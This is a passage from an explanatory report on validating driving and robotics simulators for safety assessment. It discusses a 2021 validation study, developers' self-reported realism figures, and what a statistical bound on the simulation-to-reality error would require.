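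Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles*, compared the resulting pass-or-fail verdicts with the true ones and found that the method identified a systematic simulator error in several approval scenarios. This comparison can reveal wrong approvals even when the curves match well on average. But it covers only one requirement, and a count of correct verdicts in selected scenarios doesn't give the failure rate on the road.

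### Developers' own realism figures

Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, reported in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on its own comparisons of real drives with simulated copies. Google's ranking results for its Gemini Robotics policies are also self-reported, and neither company's figures provide a statistical bound on the simulation-to-reality gap.

A high average realism score may miss the rare errors that matter most. If a developer scores each drive from 0 to 1 and the average is 0.997, as many as 0.3% of drives could have a score of zero, which is three times the failure rate the cart's contract allows. Averaging over the moments of a drive could also hide a large error in the half second before a collision.

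To support a bound, a developer would have to publish how it chose the drives, how many there were, whether it had tuned the simulator on them, and how often the error exceeded a stated distance. If the error stayed below 0.3 m in each of 1,000 independent drives not used for tuning, the developer could be 95% confident that the error would exceed that distance in at most 0.3% of further drives from the same distribution.
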